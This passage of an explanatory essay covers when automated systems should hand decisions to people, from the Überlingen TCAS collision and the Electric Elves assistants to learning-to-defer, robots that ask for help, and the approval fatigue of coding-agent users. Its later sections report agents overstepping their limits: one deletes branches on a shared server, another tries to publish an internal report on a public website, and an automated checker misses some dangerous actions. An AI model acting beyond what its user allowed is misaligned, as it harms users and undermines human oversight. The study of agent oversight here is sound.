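|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | The crew start down just as TCAS instructs them to climb | TCAS instructs the crew to descend, and they begin two seconds later |
| 33 | The copilot points out the "climb" instruction; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
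| 30 | The pilot flying pulls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 27 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down again | |
| 22 | | TCAS instructs the crew to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the crew to climb faster; the copilot points this out again | |

The Tupolev crew had noticed the other aircraft well before the first warning, and the copilot read the TCAS instruction correctly. But the controller had already given them the opposite instruction, and they were used to obeying controllers. The pull on the controls 30 seconds before the collision suggests that the pilot flying may have started to follow TCAS before the controller spoke again.

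The controller had noticed the conflict too late and was working alone while a colleague rested. He gave instructions without knowing which TCAS instructions either crew had received. Following him left the Tupolev crew worse off than staying level would have, because the Boeing was already descending on a TCAS instruction.

According to *Case Study* (Albright, 2012), pilots under American rules were to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller, while the international rules did not address such conflicts. The BFU found the international and national rules incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning 17 months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

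The BFU stressed that crews must always follow TCAS instructions, FlightGlobal reported. International rules now explicitly give those instructions priority. TCAS can be wrong, but two crews with 36 seconds left cannot negotiate, and each has to be able to count on what the other will do. LeClair and colleagues also propose a fixed order of priority for light aircraft, in which a terrain recovery overrides the autopilot's normal navigation and the pilot can override the recovery.

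## Calculating when to hand over: from Electric Elves to today's AI agents

Auto GCAS takes control without asking the pilot first. Many other systems can ask a person, and their designers have to weigh the chance of a better decision against the harm a delay could do. Researchers at the University of Southern California worked out how to calculate this trade-off after their office software made some embarrassing mistakes.

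### The Electric Elves

The Electric Elves were software assistants that about ten members of a research group used from June to December 2000. Each person's assistant, called Friday, could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. Its hardest decision was what to tell the other attendees when its user might be late for a meeting. The user usually knew the answer but might not reply in time. Replies took about five minutes on average if the user was at a workstation, and about an hour if Friday had to reach the user on a handheld device.

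Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe how the first version failed. Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to leave a decision to the user. Having asked, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. This led to new errors:

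- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

The time limit was the same whether a wrong decision would be trivial or serious. The 50 delays had a different cause. Each was sensible at that moment, and only planning ahead would have shown that one long delay was better.

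Scerri and colleagues' solution was to plan a whole sequence of transfers in advance. They wrote these plans as strings of letters. In H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, and then the agent takes the decision back. In HDA, the agent asks the human, gains time by changing the arrangements (D), and then decides itself. Changing the arrangements has drawbacks, such as the annoyance of a postponed meeting.

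### The value of asking

Suppose the machine asks a person and will take the decision back after time T. The expected value of this plan is:

**EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) [Q_A − W(T)]**

Q_H is the value of the human's decision, Q_A is the value of the agent's, and W(t) is the cost of a delay of length t. The function p(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. The first term covers replies that come by time T, and the second covers the agent taking the decision back.

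The best T follows from considering one more instant of waiting. If the person has not yet replied, they do so at some rate r, and a reply improves the decision by Q_H − Q_A. Meanwhile, the cost of delay grows at the rate W′(t). The machine should therefore keep waiting as long as:

**r × (Q_H − Q_A) > W′(t)**

Setting the derivative of EU(T) to zero gives the same rule.

In an invented example, the person's decision is worth 10 and the machine's is worth 6. The person replies at a rate of 0.2 per second, or after five seconds on average, and a delay of t seconds reduces the decision's value by 0.1t². Waiting brings an expected gain of 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 per second, while the loss from delay grows at 0.2t per second. The two rates are equal at four seconds, so the machine should take the decision back then.

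| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Decide at once | 6.00 |
| Ask, and take the decision back after 2 seconds | 7.01 |
| Ask, and take it back after 4 seconds | 7.25 |
| Ask, and take it back after 8 seconds | 6.82 |
| Ask, and wait indefinitely | 5.00 |

Waiting indefinitely, as the first Fridays did, is worse here than never asking. That result depends on how the delay cost grows. If it grew by a constant 0.5 each second, the gain of 0.8 would always be larger, and the machine should leave the decision with the person for as long as it takes. Scerri and colleagues reached the same conclusion for any case in which the delay cost does not accelerate and the response rate stays constant.

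The machine can also act to slow the growth of the delay cost, much as a car gains time by slowing down. Suppose that after four seconds it could make the cost grow only as fast as it had after two seconds. Waiting two more seconds would then be worth about 0.35, so the machine should take this action if it costs less than 0.35.

A constant response rate is unrealistic for urgent hand-offs, since drivers in simulators hardly ever took over in under a second. If the example stays the same except that nobody can respond in the first two seconds, asking is worth about 5.95, which is less than the 6 from acting at once, so the machine should not ask. If nobody can respond in the first second, asking is worth about 6.64 and still makes sense.

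The stopping rule alone would not reveal this difference, because the response rate starts at zero in both cases and a machine that considered only the next instant would never ask. The machine has to compare complete plans before it starts, and can then use the rule to decide when to stop.

### How the Elves did in daily use

The improved Friday chose its plans with a Markov decision process, a standard method for finding the best action in each situation given what may follow. The choice depended heavily on where the user was. For a small meeting with the user in the office, asking and then deciding was worth 41.9 in the researchers' model, while deciding alone was worth 14.8. For a large meeting where the user was absent and had only a passive role, both plans were worth 14.6.

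The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. It also chose the speaker for five of seven research presentations. None of the four serious mistakes happened again, and the other errors were mostly minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Users could also set fixed rules, such as never moving a meeting to lunchtime.

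This is good evidence that the new version was better than the old one, but the designers were among the users and had estimated the costs and values themselves. The Elves also led some users to arrive early at meetings, in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. A retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists privacy and social norms among the project's main lessons.

The model assumed that a user who replied was right, and it considered each decision separately. Scerri and colleagues pointed out that a person who is sent many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Waymo's remote staff ran into this problem during the San Francisco blackout.

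### Learning when a person would do better

The Elves' designers had to estimate how good each decision-maker was. A later approach, learning to defer, estimates this from examples. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a classifier, which makes predictions, together with a "rejector", which passes some cases to an expert. If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for asking the expert, the ideal rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the classifier's best guess.

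Low confidence is not enough reason for a program to hand over a decision, because the case may be even harder for the person. If a program is 60% sure of its reading of an X-ray and a radiologist gets half of similar cases right, the program should decide by itself. It should defer, however, when it is 80% sure and the radiologist gets 90% of similar cases right.

To learn this, the program treats "defer" as one more possible answer. For each training example, it minimises:

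**−log P(correct answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)**

The first part rewards the correct answer, and the second rewards deferring on cases that the expert got right. Mozannar and Sontag proved that the function that minimises this loss on average follows the ideal rule exactly. A real program has limited data and can learn only a limited range of functions, so it will only approximate the rule.

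Training the classifier first and then comparing its confidence with the expert's can fail, as Mozannar and Sontag show. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only separate cases with a straight line. A classifier trained on all the cases does badly on both groups because it has to fit both. If it is trained together with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one.

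The method needs a record of the expert's decisions, and its basic form does not account for an expert who is busy, slow or tired. Recent work has begun to address such limitations. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) deals with several experts and a limited budget, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) with experts who vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) with advice that depends on the expert.

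### Robots that ask when more than one option is left

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when a robot should ask what a person meant. For example, a person might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model, software trained to predict text, lists four possible actions, adds a fifth option for anything not listed, and assigns a confidence to each of the five. These confidences can be badly wrong, so the method calibrates them on scenarios in which people have marked the correct action.

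Suppose there are 99 such scenarios and the robot should succeed at least 90% of the time. The researchers score each scenario as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct action, so lower confidence gives a higher score. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The robot keeps only options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both remain, so the robot asks for help. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.85, no other option can reach 0.2, so the robot acts without asking.

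This procedure, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the remaining options include the correct one in at least 90% of new scenarios, on average over possible sets of calibration examples. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter version, in which the guarantee has a 99% chance of holding for the particular set they collected. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the model's lowest confidence in a correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

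The guarantee holds even if the language model is poor, because a poor model leaves more options and the robot asks more often. But it depends on several assumptions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration examples.
- The person answers every request correctly.
- The text given to the language model describes the scene correctly.
- The robot can carry out the action it chooses.

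The last two assumptions mattered in a test with a mobile robot in an office kitchen. The target was 85%, and the robot ended up with the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for an uncalibrated method that planned equally well.

Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average, so a robot could meet a 90% target while failing every time in some rare and dangerous situation. The basic method also ignores time pressure and the stakes, so it treats confusion between two blocks the same as confusion between a safe bowl and one that could start a fire. Scerri's formula includes both factors, but someone has to supply the values for them.

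### When coding agents stop and when users step in

An AI coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and use other software for a user. The agent can stop to ask a question or request permission for an action, and the user can interrupt it or approve all actions in advance.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use the company's agent, Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic explains this as a shift from checking each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, though someone who approves everything automatically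 can only stop an action by interrupting.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, found instead that users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (about 3%). Users also pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. The two studies looked at different sessions, which may explain the difference. Neither shows whether Claude Code asked at the right moments.

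### Approval fatigue

A person who has to approve one harmless command after another may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently examined some requests more closely than others.

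Anthropic also reports a more direct test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which another AI model checks each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

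Anthropic was testing its own product, and used the results to justify making auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command. These problems are less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though testers may have tired of the study as well as of the requests. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that people cannot safely approve an endless series of actions. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent evidence that it stops attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

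An earlier test, reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was less favourable. The checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one of the company's incidents, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the local copies, the same kind of ambiguity as with the two bowls.

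Careful people also get approval fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to do this (70%) than those who did not (43%). The answers are self-reported and don't show what caused the difference, but they give little reason to expect warnings about the risks to solve the problem.

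The requests are often poor cues. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, in 31 the request was uninformative, and some cases involved both. A request typically shows a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. In RPD terms, the user recognises a familiar type of request and takes the typical action of approving it.

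*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide whether to let an agent act, found that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. Past approvals are therefore an unreliable guide to what users want. A system that used them to learn what it may do without asking could repeat Friday's mistake of generalising too far from its user's past choices.

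### Asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model, rather than a study of people, to argue that asking people about more actions can make a system less safe if they tire. The figures from Anthropic's test roughly illustrate this. Suppose one system asks about everything, and its tired user catches 5% of dangerous commands. Another asks only about the riskiest actions, which include 70% of the dangerous ones, and its less tired user catches 17% of those. The second system stops about 12% of dangerous commands (0.7 × 17%), more than twice as many as the first, although it never asks about the other 30%.

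Neither result is good, which is a reason to change the kind of review as well as to ask for fewer reviews. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants to refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also lists alternatives to approving every action, such as reviewing a plan before work starts and flagging irreversible actions. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans, although the agent may not follow even a good one.

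Auto mode is close to what Scerri and colleagues call a strategy. When the checker blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control goes back to the user, or the program stops if no user is present. These limits are fixed, like Friday's five minutes, but when the agent reaches one, it asks the user or stops instead of making a risky decision itself.

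### Pausing is easier, but catching up is harder

A coding agent can often wait safely, unlike a car on a motorway. Pausing before it edits a file usually only delays the work. In the formula, the delay cost grows slowly, so the agent can leave a decision with the user for hours. The user can also reverse many mistakes, because developers keep earlier versions of their code. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, though Claude classified the actions, often without information about what happened afterwards.

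That small share deserves most of the user's attention. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Auto mode blocked this, but if the report had been published, someone could have copied it before the page was deleted. Pausing is not always safe either, since an agent that stops halfway through changing a live database may leave it unusable.

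The user's harder problem is working out what has already happened. A driver who looks up can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but someone returning to a coding agent may find changes in dozens of files, made for reasons that are no longer obvious. By January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code lasted more than 45 minutes, though the median was about 45 seconds. In Wu's survey, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

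The captain of Air France 447 faced a similar problem when he returned to the cockpit, but he had no time to reconstruct the previous minute and a half. A developer usually has time, if the agent stops before doing something irreversible and there is a usable record of its actions. Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.
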